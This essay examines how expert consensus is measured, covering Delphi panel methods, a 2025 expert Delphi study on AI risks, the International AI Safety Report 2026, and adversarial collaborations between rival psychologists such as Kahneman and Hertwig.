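Real panelists conform less than this implies, at least when they can discuss their answers. In *Nature and Predictors of Response Changes in Modified-Delphi Panels*, Khodyakov and Chen examined 1,846 cases in which a panelist could revise a response. Panelists moved toward the consensus in 28% of cases and away from it in 19%. How actively they took part in the discussion helped predict whether they changed their responses and in which direction.

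### Panels given false group answers

Several researchers have tested the group's influence on panelists by lying to them about what the group thought. In 1971 Frederick Cyphert and Walter Gant falsified the feedback on one statement that their panel had rated below average. *The Delphi Technique* (Hsu and Sandford, 2007) recounts that the panel then rated it above average. Cyphert and Gant concluded that Delphi could mold opinion as well as collect it.

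Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer also gave false feedback to a panel, a class of 21 transportation planners who rated nine goals for a new road or transit line on a nine-point scale. One goal was to keep construction and operating costs low. The panelists seemed to agree on its rating after the first round, so the researchers redrew the chart of their ratings to make the average much lower. A number of panelists then lowered their ratings.

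The researchers then showed the class its real second-round ratings. By the third round, most of the panelists who had moved were back near their original position, although a slight drop in the ratings was permanent. The researchers thought these panelists no longer felt isolated because the group seemed to be coming round to their view. So they had probably never changed their minds about costs. The researchers warned that anonymity might encourage people to "capitulate, but only on paper", and noted that the panelists who conformed most were also unhappy with the exercise.

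The class recovered after receiving false feedback once. In later experiments with groups of officers, the experimenters manipulated the statistics to move answers to the value they wanted, with considerable success, and extra rounds increased the effect. More rounds can correct a false impression only if the later feedback is accurate.

Sackman cites a 1938 study by McGregor as further evidence of suggestibility, but this evidence is less convincing. McGregor asked people to predict the membership of the US Communist Party, which was about 35,000. Without any information, 7% of one group guessed between 150,000 and 200,000. After he gave them past figures that he had multiplied by five, 76% guessed in that range. Trusting what looks like a membership record is sensible, and doing so doesn't show that someone would give up a considered opinion to match a median.

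### Who drops out

Attrition can also make a panel look united. Häder and Häder call this attrition "panel mortality" in *Neuere Entwicklungen bei der Delphi-Methode* (1998). In 1984 Michael Bardecki reported that panelists with extreme views were more likely to drop out of a Delphi than those closer to the group's average. Rowe and Wright point out that he did not fully describe the study, so it's hard to know how large the effect was.

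The finding is plausible all the same. Each round reminds a dissenter that most colleagues disagree, and often demands a written defense.

Suppose 20 panelists vote on a statement and consensus requires 75% agreement. Fourteen agree and six do not, so agreement is 70% and the statement fails. Four of the six dissenters leave before the next round. Everyone who remains votes as before, so agreement rises to 14 out of 16, or 87.5%, and the organizers can report a consensus even though nobody has changed their mind.

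Even two departures would have been enough, since 14 out of 18 is 78%. The published response rate wouldn't give much warning either, because with four people gone it is still 80%, which most readers would think respectable. If the four had been a random sample of the panel, agreement would on average have stayed at 70%, so why people leave matters more than how many leave.

Some people leave because the questionnaire is too long. Elizabeth Gargon and colleagues studied Delphi surveys used to choose which outcomes every trial of a disease should measure, and found that surveys with more items had significantly lower response rates (*Higher number of items associated with significantly lower response rates in COS Delphi surveys*, 2019). Dropout of this kind shrinks a panel, but it needn't bias the result unless the people who leave hold different opinions from those who stay.

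Organizers can also make attrition worse by inviting only those who answered the previous round, which permanently excludes anyone who misses one questionnaire. In 2021 Anne Boel and colleagues compared this practice with inviting the entire original panel to every round. The final results were similar, but the researchers still preferred inviting everyone because it represents the original panel better and reduces the risk of false consensus.

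Organizers can easily check whether dropout affected the result by comparing the last ratings of the people who left with those of the people who stayed. In the example above, including the leavers' last votes would bring the count back to 14 out of 20, and the organizers would have to report that the panel had missed its threshold. This check can't recover the views of people who refused the first invitation, which may also differ from the panel's.

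### How the definition of consensus decides the result

Most Delphi organizers define consensus as a minimum percentage of panelists who agree, or as a narrow interquartile range. The same answers can meet one definition and fail the other. In the table below, 20 panelists start by rating a statement on a nine-point scale, where 7 or more means they agree.

| Ratings | Share who agree (75% needed) | Interquartile range (2 points or less needed) |
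|---|---|---|
| 14 panelists give 8, six give 2 | 70%: no consensus | 6 points: no consensus |
| The same panel after four dissenters leave | 87.5%: consensus | 0 points: consensus |
| Ten panelists give 6, ten give 7 | 50%: no consensus | 1 point: consensus |
| 16 panelists give 8, four give 2 | 80%: consensus | 0 points: consensus |

The interquartile range can be zero while almost a quarter of the panel firmly disagrees, as the last row shows. In the third row, the panelists' ratings are close together, but half of the panelists don't quite endorse the statement. Whether a percentage counts as consensus also depends on the chosen threshold. With a threshold of 70%, the panel in the first row would have reached consensus before anyone left.

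Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer proposed a different stopping rule, based on whether the group's answers have stopped changing. They counted how many panelists chose each rating in one round and in the next, and added up the differences. Then they halved the total, because each move changes the count for two ratings, and divided by the size of the panel. For one transportation goal, the differences added up to 12, or six net moves among 21 panelists, a change of 29%. In the next round the change was 10%.

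They treated the group's ratings as stable if the change between rounds was below 15%, because about that share of panelists moved even when they had already chosen the most common rating. They admitted that the cutoff has no basis in statistical theory. But the rule lets organizers stop while the panel is still divided, and the first panel in the table would pass if its members repeated their ratings. Because the rule measures change in the group as a whole, it would miss two panelists who swapped sides.

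An organizer who chooses a definition of consensus after seeing the data can usually find agreement somewhere, because there are so many definitions to choose from. Ivan Diamond and colleagues reviewed 100 Delphi studies in *Defining consensus* (2014). Ninety-eight set out to assess consensus, but only 72 defined it. The most common definition was percentage agreement, with a median threshold of 75%. Eighty-six studies reported that the panel had reached consensus, but only 42 of those had set a threshold in advance. Seventy studies stopped after a fixed number of rounds, regardless of how much the panel agreed.

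Sean Grant, Marika Booth and Dmitry Khodyakov warned in a 2018 article that without a preregistered analysis plan, researchers can try different definitions of consensus until their data meet one, then report only that one.

Recent guidelines are meant to close this loophole. CREDES, which Saskia Jünger and colleagues developed for palliative care in 2017, asks organizers to define consensus beforehand and to decide what they will do if the panel doesn't reach it. It also treats stable disagreement as an informative result. ACCORD, a 2024 checklist for biomedical consensus studies, covers how organizers defined consensus and how many people responded. Readers can spot dubious choices more easily when organizers follow these guidelines, but a panelist's final rating may still be insincere.

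### Panels that do not seek consensus

RAND's early Delphi practitioners noticed that on a few questions the answers clustered around two values, as if the panel contained two schools of thought. Around 1970 Murray Turoff designed a version of Delphi for such disputes, called the policy Delphi. He thought a policy question has no experts, only informed advocates and referees, so the organizers recruit people who disagree and try to bring out the best case for each side.

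The panelists first help list the issues and the options. They rate how desirable and feasible each option is, and how important and reliable each argument is. The organizers then look for the source of each disagreement. Two people may reject the same proposal because one thinks it harmful and the other thinks it impossible, and a single scale of agreement would hide the difference. In the last round, the panelists reconsider the options in light of one another's reasons, but they are not required to agree.

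Linstone and Turoff's book includes Irene Anne Jillson's policy Delphi on drug abuse, which had 39 respondents. In the first round, they wrote 184 comments on 12 policy statements. Jillson returned the comments and asked everyone to rate their importance, but the group's positions on the original statements did not shift much. She also found that 70% of respondents who considered themselves policy experts thought patients who entered treatment should have to stay for a minimum time, compared with 23% of the others. A single percentage for the whole panel would have hidden this split.

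The panel also showed that agreement can depend heavily on which options the organizers offer. Support for legalizing marijuana fell from 42% to 32% between the first two rounds, but 81% supported a new proposal to decriminalize personal use. Some panelists who seemed to disagree about marijuana may just have lacked a statement they could all accept.

A panel on AI risk could easily split into two groups. Suppose ten panelists put the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% and ten put it at 20%. The mean and the median are both about 10%, which none of the panelists believes. A more useful report would give the size and median of each group and show whether either changed between rounds. It would also list the arguments each group rated most important, although these might still be talking points.

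## Two expert panels on AI risks: a Delphi study and the International AI Safety Report

In the second half of 2025, two large groups of experts were assessing the risks of AI. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts for numerical estimates in a Delphi survey. A team led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was writing the second *International AI Safety Report* at the request of governments. Members of both groups disagreed among themselves, and the two projects recorded the disagreement very differently.

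### How the Delphi study worked

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed experts from 37 countries from September to November 2025 about 24 risks, including toxic content and AI systems that pursue their own goals. Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

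For each risk, each expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm that might occur by 2030: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Someone might put 10 points on minor harm, 50 on substantial, 30 on severe and 10 on catastrophic. The researchers defined each level for ten kinds of harm. Catastrophic harm could mean, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or the collapse of democracy around the world.

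The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The researchers kept the second description short because they feared that a specific figure, such as a percentage of GDP, would anchor the answers. They acknowledge that different experts may therefore have imagined different policies.

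The experts also used five-point scales to rate how vulnerable seven groups (such as AI developers, AI users and regulators) were to each risk and how responsible each group was for addressing it. For these ratings, the researchers counted the experts as having reached consensus only if at least 90% of them were within one point of the median and more than 60% chose the median itself. Without the second condition, a panel spread evenly over three neighboring ratings would have counted as a consensus.

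That is the rule in the paper's main text. The supplement puts the second threshold at 50%, and the charts mark consensus by the first condition alone. Suppose 50 experts rate a group's vulnerability, and 28 give it a 5, 18 a 4 and four a 3. Then 92% are within a point of the median and 56% are exactly at the median. That is a consensus according to the supplement and the charts, but not according to the main text. This looks more like an editing slip than an attempt to find agreement, but it makes the study's counts of consensus hard to interpret.

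### Where the experts agreed

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks an average probability of at least 10% of causing a catastrophe by 2030. With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm were each at 12%, and power centralization was at 11%, as was inequality and unemployment. None of the 24 fell below 5%. The table gives the figures for the five risks with the highest average severity.

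| Risk | Raters | Catastrophe by 2030, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| People using AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 68 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
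| False information | 71 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

The interval for false information extends below 10%, so at least one of the 18 risks is borderline. Saeri and colleagues describe 10% as a reference level for comparing risks and acknowledge that small changes to the definitions could move some risks across it. They also warn against combining the figures. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85%, but these risks overlap, and nobody asked the experts for an overall probability.

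The panel's estimates of typical harm clustered around "substantial", but the averages also hide sharp disagreement about how likely a catastrophe was. One expert gave governance failure a 40% chance of causing one, while the panel average was about 14%. The researchers did not apply their consensus rule to these estimates, because such rules don't suit probability distributions. That choice is sensible, but it means the study's best-known result is not a consensus by the study's own standard.

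The experts agreed more about who is vulnerable, at least at the top of the scale. They reached consensus in 81% of cases where the median rating was "extremely vulnerable", compared with 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable". For instance, they agreed that AI users are extremely vulnerable to power centralization. Ratings of responsibility followed a similar pattern. For most risks, the experts reached consensus that the developers of general-purpose AI bear high or primary responsibility, and they gave governments, regulators and standards bodies similarly high ratings.

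This pattern is partly arithmetic. A median of 5 requires at least half the experts to choose 5, but a median of 3 can come from a panel split between 1s and 5s with a few people in the middle. A median near the middle of the scale may therefore reflect either shared uncertainty or disagreement.

The experts' main worries varied more. When all 272 could pick up to three risks that concerned them most, only 26.8% picked the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks. Each risk would have averaged 12.5% if every expert had picked three at random, so their choices overlapped somewhat.

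### Disagreements about facts, values and words

Saeri and colleagues consider the disagreement about vulnerability largely empirical, since better evidence could show who is exposed to which risks. They consider the disagreement about responsibility largely normative. Data cannot settle whether a company that rents out computing power should be responsible for the damage its customers' AI agents cause when they interact.

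Many of the experts' written comments fit this division. One expert compared AI to knives and argued that if the law blamed manufacturers for stabbings, they would make only blunt knives, so users should bear more responsibility. Another thought that call centers adopting chatbots should look after the workers they displace, because nobody expects makers of solar cells to look after coal miners. A third compared AI to social media and put the burden on the companies "upstream".

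But some of the disagreement was about what words mean, which neither of the researchers' two categories covers. One expert rated regulators "minimally responsible" for fraud, arguing that a judge is not responsible for crimes. A colleague who rated them "primarily responsible" might want regulators to do the same things. For attacks on AI systems, one expert objected to calling users highly vulnerable, because attackers target developers and deployers, even though users often suffer the harm. More evidence about cyberattacks would not resolve that objection, because it is about what "vulnerable" means.

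The rating scale may have caused some of the confusion. The researchers defined responsibility as a combination of obligation, capability and causal influence, but asked for a single number. Two experts could both have given a company a 4, one meaning that it ought to act and the other that it is able to. The researchers acknowledge that they did not separate these meanings.

### Who joined and who left

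Panelists needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions on AI governance and risk. Almost 99% had two years' experience working on AI risk. These criteria are close to the reverse of NIH's rule, which excluded anyone who had published a position on a conference's topic. The researchers wanted people who could tell 24 technical risks apart, but the criteria probably excluded many risk skeptics, because someone who thinks AI risk is overblown is unlikely to spend two years working on it.

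The researchers recruited through a database of experts, participants' referrals, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. They could track responses to 826 invitations, and 163 people (20%) accepted. They acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risks may be unusually concerned about them, and that experts may worry most about their own specialties. They also note that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

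Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. As in any Delphi study, the loss of the other 58 could have made the panel look more united. The paper and its supplement don't compare those who left with those who stayed, or report how far ratings moved between rounds. The researchers have made their data public, so others may be able to check both.

Dropout alone probably didn't produce the highest estimates. Suppose 21% of the people who rated dangerous capabilities left, the published average excludes them, and they would all have put the probability of catastrophe at zero. Including them would lower the average from 21.5% to 17%. Under the same assumptions, an average of 12% would fall to 9.4%, so dropout could have affected the count of 18. The 663 people who did not take up a tracked invitation are a bigger source of uncertainty.

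Conformity is hard to assess without the figures for each round. The organizers pre-filled each expert's earlier answers, which made it easy to leave them unchanged. Some experts changed their ratings anyway. After reading the others' comments, one raised the education sector's rating from "minimally vulnerable" to "highly vulnerable" to the risks of interacting AI agents. Another expert insisted that every group was at least highly vulnerable to false information and wrote, "It may not be consensus, but I stand by my rating". The researchers chose these comments as illustrations, so they don't show which reaction was more common.

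The experts also saw AI-generated summaries of their colleagues' comments, with the full comments available underneath. The published example, about AI systems that pursue their own goals, mostly covers reasons for worry but also reports that some experts think AI has no real goals. A language model therefore partly determined what the panel learned, though the researchers say they reviewed all the AI-generated material.

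### A million deaths or $100 billion

The definition of catastrophe probably affected the results more than dropout did. If a million deaths are as bad as a $100 billion loss, each death is equivalent to a loss of $100,000. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year were out of work for a year, the losses would count as catastrophic even if society was flourishing.

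Several experts apparently divided $100 billion by the five years of the forecast and treated $20 billion a year as the threshold for a "catastrophe". One of them wrote that AI-assisted cyberattacks already caused far more damage than that, and another wrote the same about AI-enabled financial scams. For these two, a catastrophe was already under way. The researchers had first set the threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after learning in pilot tests that some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. "Severe" losses still ended at $10 billion, and one expert asked where a loss between $10 billion and $100 billion belonged.

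A risk skeptic could therefore give fraud a high probability of causing a catastrophe and still consider human extinction a fantasy. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Their own 10% doesn't contradict those estimates, because it is for a different question, and it provides little evidence on the question that ultimately divides the concerned side from the skeptics.

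It is also unclear how much of a harm AI has to cause for it to count. In a comment on Slattery's announcement of the study, *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk, not just AI. He suggested that if they would barely change, AI may only have become associated with the risks as people built it into everything, without increasing them. One of the study's experts had similarly asked whether to count all the harm or only the difference from a world without AI.

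Readers of summaries could easily miss these complications. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the full definition, but only after saying there is a "very real risk" of an international catastrophe. Peter Slattery, one of the study's core researchers, was more careful when he spoke to Burnham for *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, saying the researchers were not predicting that these things would definitely happen, only identifying what experts thought worth attention.

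The project's website also goes beyond the survey. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* says that "Experts point to three implications", including stronger controls and rules with enforcement. Many of the experts are among the paper's 188 co-authors and may well favor such rules, but the survey didn't ask them which measures to adopt.

### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

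The governments that met at Bletchley Park in England for the 2023 AI Safety Summit started the *International AI Safety Report* to get a shared scientific account of what advanced AI can do, what risks it poses and how people can manage them. The first edition appeared in January 2025, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in February 2026. It makes no specific policy recommendations.

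The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, in *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, described the second edition as the work of more than 100 independent experts. But a team of just over 30 drafted the text, and outside specialists commented on early versions. An advisory panel nominated by governments and international organizations then reviewed a full draft, as did senior advisers and reviewers from companies and civil society.

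The writers had full discretion over the content, and Bengio, as chair, had ultimate responsibility. The governments' nominees gave only technical feedback. Governments asked for the report and Britain commissioned it, but they did not have to agree on its wording. This protects the writers from a government that dislikes a finding, but it also gives a lot of influence to a chair who has warned about extreme risks from AI.

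Both sides of the dispute worked on the report. Rishi Bommasani and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI's effects to arrive at the pace of human and organizational change, were in the writing group, and their co-author Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers on the concerned side, were also senior advisers. According to a disclaimer, the text doesn't necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or any supporting government, so listing both Narayanan and Hinton doesn't show that they agree on any particular sentence.

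The list of governments has also changed. A British government notice of July 2025, *International AI Safety Report*, described a panel with nominees from all 30 countries invited to the Bletchley summit, together with the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The 2026 edition lists the same three organizations and 29 countries, including China but not the United States, which attended the summit. Whether a government has a nominee on the panel doesn't show whether it accepts the findings. But the notice also gave panel members the job of promoting the findings at home, and the United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based, has no one on the panel to do that.

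### How the writers describe disagreement

The writers can avoid some disagreements by leaving a subject out. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and AI's effects on the environment. For 2026, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to "emerging risks" from the most capable systems, partly to avoid duplicating the work of a new UN scientific panel. Environmental harm was one of the five risks that the Delphi experts kept above 10% even with mitigations, so its absence from the 2026 edition's scope doesn't mean that experts have stopped worrying about it.

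When the International AI Safety Report covers a disagreement, it usually describes the positions without identifying who holds them. For example, it reports that economists disagree about the size of future effects on jobs. Some expect new jobs to offset the losses, and others think automation could greatly reduce employment and wages. The summary doesn't indicate whether the economists are evenly divided or whether one view has only a few supporters.

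Their summary of AI progress is even harder to disagree with. They consider it plausible that between now and 2030 progress will slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. Capability skeptics and people who expect an explosion of AI abilities could both accept that, and nothing that happens before 2030 is likely to contradict it. It fails the last of the three tests of real agreement because it doesn't narrow anyone's expectations. The writers also say that all the contributors, despite their differences, believe constructive and transparent scientific discussion of AI is necessary. That belief fails the test for the same reason.

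In other passages, the writers make more definite claims. They state that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities to escape human control with no clear way to regain it, but were improving in relevant areas. A risk skeptic might have preferred to omit the second half of that statement, and a concerned researcher might have wanted to emphasize it more. An AI system that escaped control soon after publication would have contradicted the statement. On jobs, the writers report that early evidence showed no effect on overall employment but some decline in demand for early-career workers in occupations such as writing. Other researchers can check that claim against employment records.

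### Dissent in numbers and in prose

The Delphi study shows how many people rated each risk and how uncertain each average is. The published averages don't show whether the panel split into two camps, but in principle anyone can use the data to check. The weakness is that people may have different events in mind when they give the same number, as the experts who thought fraud had already passed the threshold probably did.

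Prose can clarify what people disagree about. The passage on jobs describes a disagreement among economists over whether new work will replace the old, which a row of probabilities would not reveal. But "some" and "others" could describe a 50-50 split or a 95-5 split. The AI-generated summary in the Delphi had the same fault, though its readers could open the individual comments. Bengio and colleagues describe their review process in some detail but mention neither a vote nor a minority statement like the one Sullivan and Zern wrote about mammograms.

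The two approaches could be combined. The 2026 edition includes forecasts made with the Forecasting Research Institute and four OECD scenarios for 2030, which range from stagnation to faster progress. Each writer and senior adviser could anonymously assign a probability to every scenario and give their main reason. Readers would then see whether there was a broad consensus with a few dissenters or a deep split behind the sentence about progress, and would eventually learn which estimates were more accurate.

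Even then, nobody would know which reasons were cruxes. The Delphi experts explained their ratings and read one another's explanations, but the researchers didn't ask what evidence would change their minds. Saeri and colleagues write that the Delphi method "exposes rather than resolves" the remaining disagreements, and suggest that adversarial collaboration might do more to resolve them.

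## Adversarial collaboration between rival psychologists

In an adversarial collaboration, the two sides have to say, before they see the results, what evidence would change their minds. Psychologists have run such projects since the 1980s, usually on disputes narrow enough to test with an experiment.

### The procedure

In an ordinary scientific dispute, one researcher publishes a finding, a rival publishes a critique, and the first researcher replies. American Scientist's *Teams of Rivals* (2025) recounts that Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who had won the Nobel Prize in economics, lamented the needless acrimony of such exchanges in 2003. By then he had already written a protocol for an alternative. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, published a version of it that they had revised after trying it on a dispute of their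 own. Cory Clark and Philip Tetlock, who founded the Adversarial Collaboration Project to help researchers settle disputes, put more weight on describing the opponent fairly in *Adversarial collaboration: The next science reform* (2023). Together, the two versions come to five steps:

1. Each side states the other's position until the other accepts the description as fair. If the two sides turn out to mean different things by the same word, the dispute may end here.
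2. They agree on a test that could change both their minds, at least to some extent.
3. Each side writes down what each result would mean, including results it doesn't expect. A neutral arbiter keeps the record, so that nobody can misremember it later.
4. The arbiter, whom both sides trust, settles disagreements about the design and controls the data.
5. Everyone publishes together, whatever the result. Sides that still disagree write separate discussions of a length fixed in advance. If one side refuses to cooperate, the arbiter may publish with the other and report what happened.

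Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman also advised participants to accept in advance that the first experiment would be inconclusive. Each side may then propose one more experiment, drawing on the "hindsight wisdom" that people tend to acquire when they dislike a result. Without this limit, the losing side could keep asking for more.

Researchers who work alone tend to choose methods that suit their own theory, often without noticing, but a rival has a strong motive to notice. Mayo, in *Severity and Adversarial Collaborations*, quotes Ceci and colleagues, who argue that this motive to test the other side severely should give readers more confidence in the conclusions. That seems right if the result could count against either side's theory, but rivals can also agree on a test that puts neither theory at risk. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a study from a collaboration on theories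 of consciousness, warns that looking for a test on which every theory makes a prediction can lead to one that is peripheral to the theories.

### Differences missing from the published papers

Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman called their method new. Four months later, in an *Erratum* (2001), they apologized to Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke, who had used much the same method in 1988.

Latham and Erez disagreed about whether people perform better when they help set their own goals. Erez had evidence that they do, and Latham had evidence that assigned goals work about as well. According to *It Was Science at Its Best*, a retrospective from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, they studied each other's experiments, then met with Locke as mediator to list differences that might explain the conflicting results.

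Latham and Erez came up with five possible reasons their results differed, including these four. Latham's tasks seemed more important than Erez's. Erez's participants discussed goals in groups of five or six, while each of Latham's dealt with a supervisor or experimenter. Half of Erez's participants had set their own goals before the experimenter gave them new ones, which may have annoyed them. Erez worked in Israel, a more collectivist society than the United States and Canada, where Latham worked.

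The fifth difference was in what the experimenters said to participants. Latham's experimenters thanked them for taking part and told them that the goal was difficult but attainable, while Erez's stated the score to reach and the time allowed. Neither researcher could have learned this from the other's papers, because neither had published the instructions in full.

Latham and Erez jointly designed four experiments. They agreed afterwards that assigning people a goal works as well as letting them help set it, if the experimenter explains and encourages the goal, an approach they called "tell and sell". The other factors had little or no effect, or affected people's commitment to a goal but not their performance. Letting people help set a goal works better than giving them a curt order. Both researchers had probably been right about their own experiments, because one had compared participation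 with a curt order and the other with a friendly explanation.

Their article disclosed the experimenters' mistakes and ended with a separate commentary from each of the three. Some disagreements remained.

### A disagreement that survived three experiments

Kahneman's dispute with Ralph Hertwig was about a famous puzzle in which Kahneman and Amos Tversky described Linda, a bright and outspoken 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. Most people judged that Linda was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman and Tversky thought people were judging by resemblance, since Linda sounds more like a feminist bank teller than a typical bank teller.

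Other psychologists found that the error shrank or disappeared when they asked how many women out of 200 like Linda fitted each description. Kahneman and Tversky replied that the error returned when each person judged only one description and couldn't compare the two. Hertwig suspected that the word "and" caused the error. Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party also invites friends who are not colleagues. If people read "bank tellers and active feminists" in the same way, they are right to give a larger number than for bank tellers alone.

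Hertwig tested this on students in Munich. They estimated that out of 1,000 women like Linda, 132 were bank tellers and 337 were "bank tellers and active feminists", but only 125 were "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement". Kahneman accepted that the last wording removed the error, but thought it gave the answer away. Hertwig then proposed "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement" and predicted that this wording would also remove the error, while Kahneman predicted that it would not.

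Barbara Mellers served as arbiter and collected the data. In the first experiment, each student estimated how many of 100 women like Linda fitted one description, and how many were high school teachers. After seeing the results, Hertwig proposed dropping the high school teacher category, while Kahneman proposed using five extra categories and asking students to rank them all first.

| Experiment | Extra categories | "Bank tellers" | Joined by "and" | Joined by "and are" |
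|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, joint design | One | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| 2, Hertwig's proposal | None | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| 3, Kahneman's proposal | Five, ranked first | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

With "and are", the students made the error in the first and third experiments but not in the second, so each man's prediction came true in the experiment he had proposed. Both men had expected "who are" to remove the error in the first experiment, but it did not.

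Kahneman wrote that the first and third experiments had conclusively refuted the idea that the word "and" caused the error. The second had surprised him completely. He suggested that students who saw only one description read its wording more carefully. He admitted that he had come up with this explanation after the fact, and proposed testing it by giving students something else to do at the same time, which should make the error return.

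Hertwig pointed out that between the second and third experiments, the estimate for bank tellers fell by seven points, while the estimate for "and are" rose by only one. He concluded that researchers could make the error appear or disappear by choosing the extra categories. His comparison is loose, because the students in the third experiment came from a different university and the groups were less than half as large.

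Both explanations fit the data. Under the protocol, each side says in advance what an unwelcome result would mean. But people can do this only for results they can imagine, and none of the three had imagined that the extra categories would matter so much. Hertwig did concede that the ambiguity of "and" was only one cause of the error, and Kahneman conceded that some conditions override judgment by resemblance.

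Twenty years later, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the study in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. FORRT's atlas of replications records a mixed outcome in its entry on *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* Participants again made the error about Linda, and the ambiguity of "and" did not explain it, which favors Kahneman on the original question. But participants did not make the error about James, a second character from the 2001 study.

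### Two claims that were both partly right

Some rivals have found that their claims were true of different people. Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions within seconds, while Kahneman had studied confident experts whose predictions were worse than those of simple formulas. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), which they wrote without running an experiment and subtitled "A failure to disagree", gives two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition: the expert's environment must contain stable regularities, and the expert must have had long practice with good feedback. Firefighters often meet both conditions, while stock pickers and long-range political forecasters do not, and how confident experts feel is a poor guide to whether their intuition deserves trust.

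By that standard, neither side's intuition about an AI catastrophe deserves much trust, because nobody has had feedback on such forecasts.

Kahneman also had a dispute about whether higher incomes make people happier. In 2010 he and Angus Deaton reported that people's day-to-day happiness rose with income up to about $75,000 a year and then leveled off. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth reported that happiness kept rising well beyond that, based on a phone app that asked more than 33,000 working adults at random moments how they felt. Killingsworth and Kahneman then worked together, with Mellers as facilitator, and published *Income and emotional well-being: A conflict resolved* in 2023.

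They noticed that Kahneman and Deaton had asked yes-or-no questions about the previous day. Most people with good incomes said they were happy, so the questions could not show whether they would be even happier with more money. The questions were better at detecting unhappiness. If Kahneman and Deaton had in effect measured unhappiness, the leveling off should appear in Killingsworth's data too, but only among unhappy people.

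Among roughly the least happy fifth, happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 and then stopped rising. Among everyone else it kept rising, and among the happiest people it rose faster at high incomes. Killingsworth had been right that average happiness keeps rising with income, and Kahneman had been right that beyond some point higher incomes no longer go with less misery. Neither had expected the pattern to differ between happy and unhappy people. They tested the new hypothesis on data that one of them already had, so the result would be more convincing if it held in a fresh sample. Still, the exercise took little work, and another exchange of critiques would probably not have led either of them to look at the least happy people separately.

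### Agreeing on the numbers but not on their meaning

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether conservatives think more rigidly than liberals. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) brought together researchers who had defended three different answers: that conservatives are more rigid, that both sides are equally rigid, and that people at both extremes are more rigid than moderates.

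The rivals listed 44 ways of measuring rigidity and struck out every measure that any of them considered flawed or biased. The only one left was how far people change a belief after seeing evidence. They then tested 52 political statements on about 2,000 people to find pairs equally fair to both sides. In one pair, the statements were that Republicans are more intolerant of other ethnic groups and that Democrats are more intolerant of other political attitudes.

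In two preregistered studies with 6,181 Americans in total, participants rated the accuracy of such statements from 0 to 100, read supporting evidence attributed to a university, and rated them again. A moderator who had taken no side in the dispute analyzed the data. In the first study, liberals moved an average of 20.4 points toward the evidence and conservatives moved 17.7. In the second, liberals moved 14.7 points and conservatives 12.8. People with more extreme views also tended to move slightly less than moderates.

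All the rivals accept these numbers. As Bowes and colleagues acknowledge, researchers who think conservatives are more rigid can point out that the difference went the same way in both studies. Those who think the two sides are alike can reply that a difference of two or three points is close to nothing.

The team could have prevented this by agreeing beforehand on how small a difference would count as none. They deliberately didn't, because any cutoff seemed arbitrary, and planned to interpret the results together. The gaps were 2.7 and 1.9 points. If the team had agreed to count a gap of less than five points as no difference, the researchers who expected no difference would have won. If they had agreed to count any statistically significant gap as a difference, the other side would have won. Either cutoff would have been arbitrary, but nobody could have accused the others of choosing it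 to suit the result.

Because the team struck out 43 measures, the study also gives people who trust those measures little reason to abandon them. Earlier researchers, often using the rejected measures, had reported stronger links between conservatism and rigidity. Bowes and colleagues suspect that some of those measures had political content built into them, which would explain the stronger links.

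### What the AI did in the minority salience dispute

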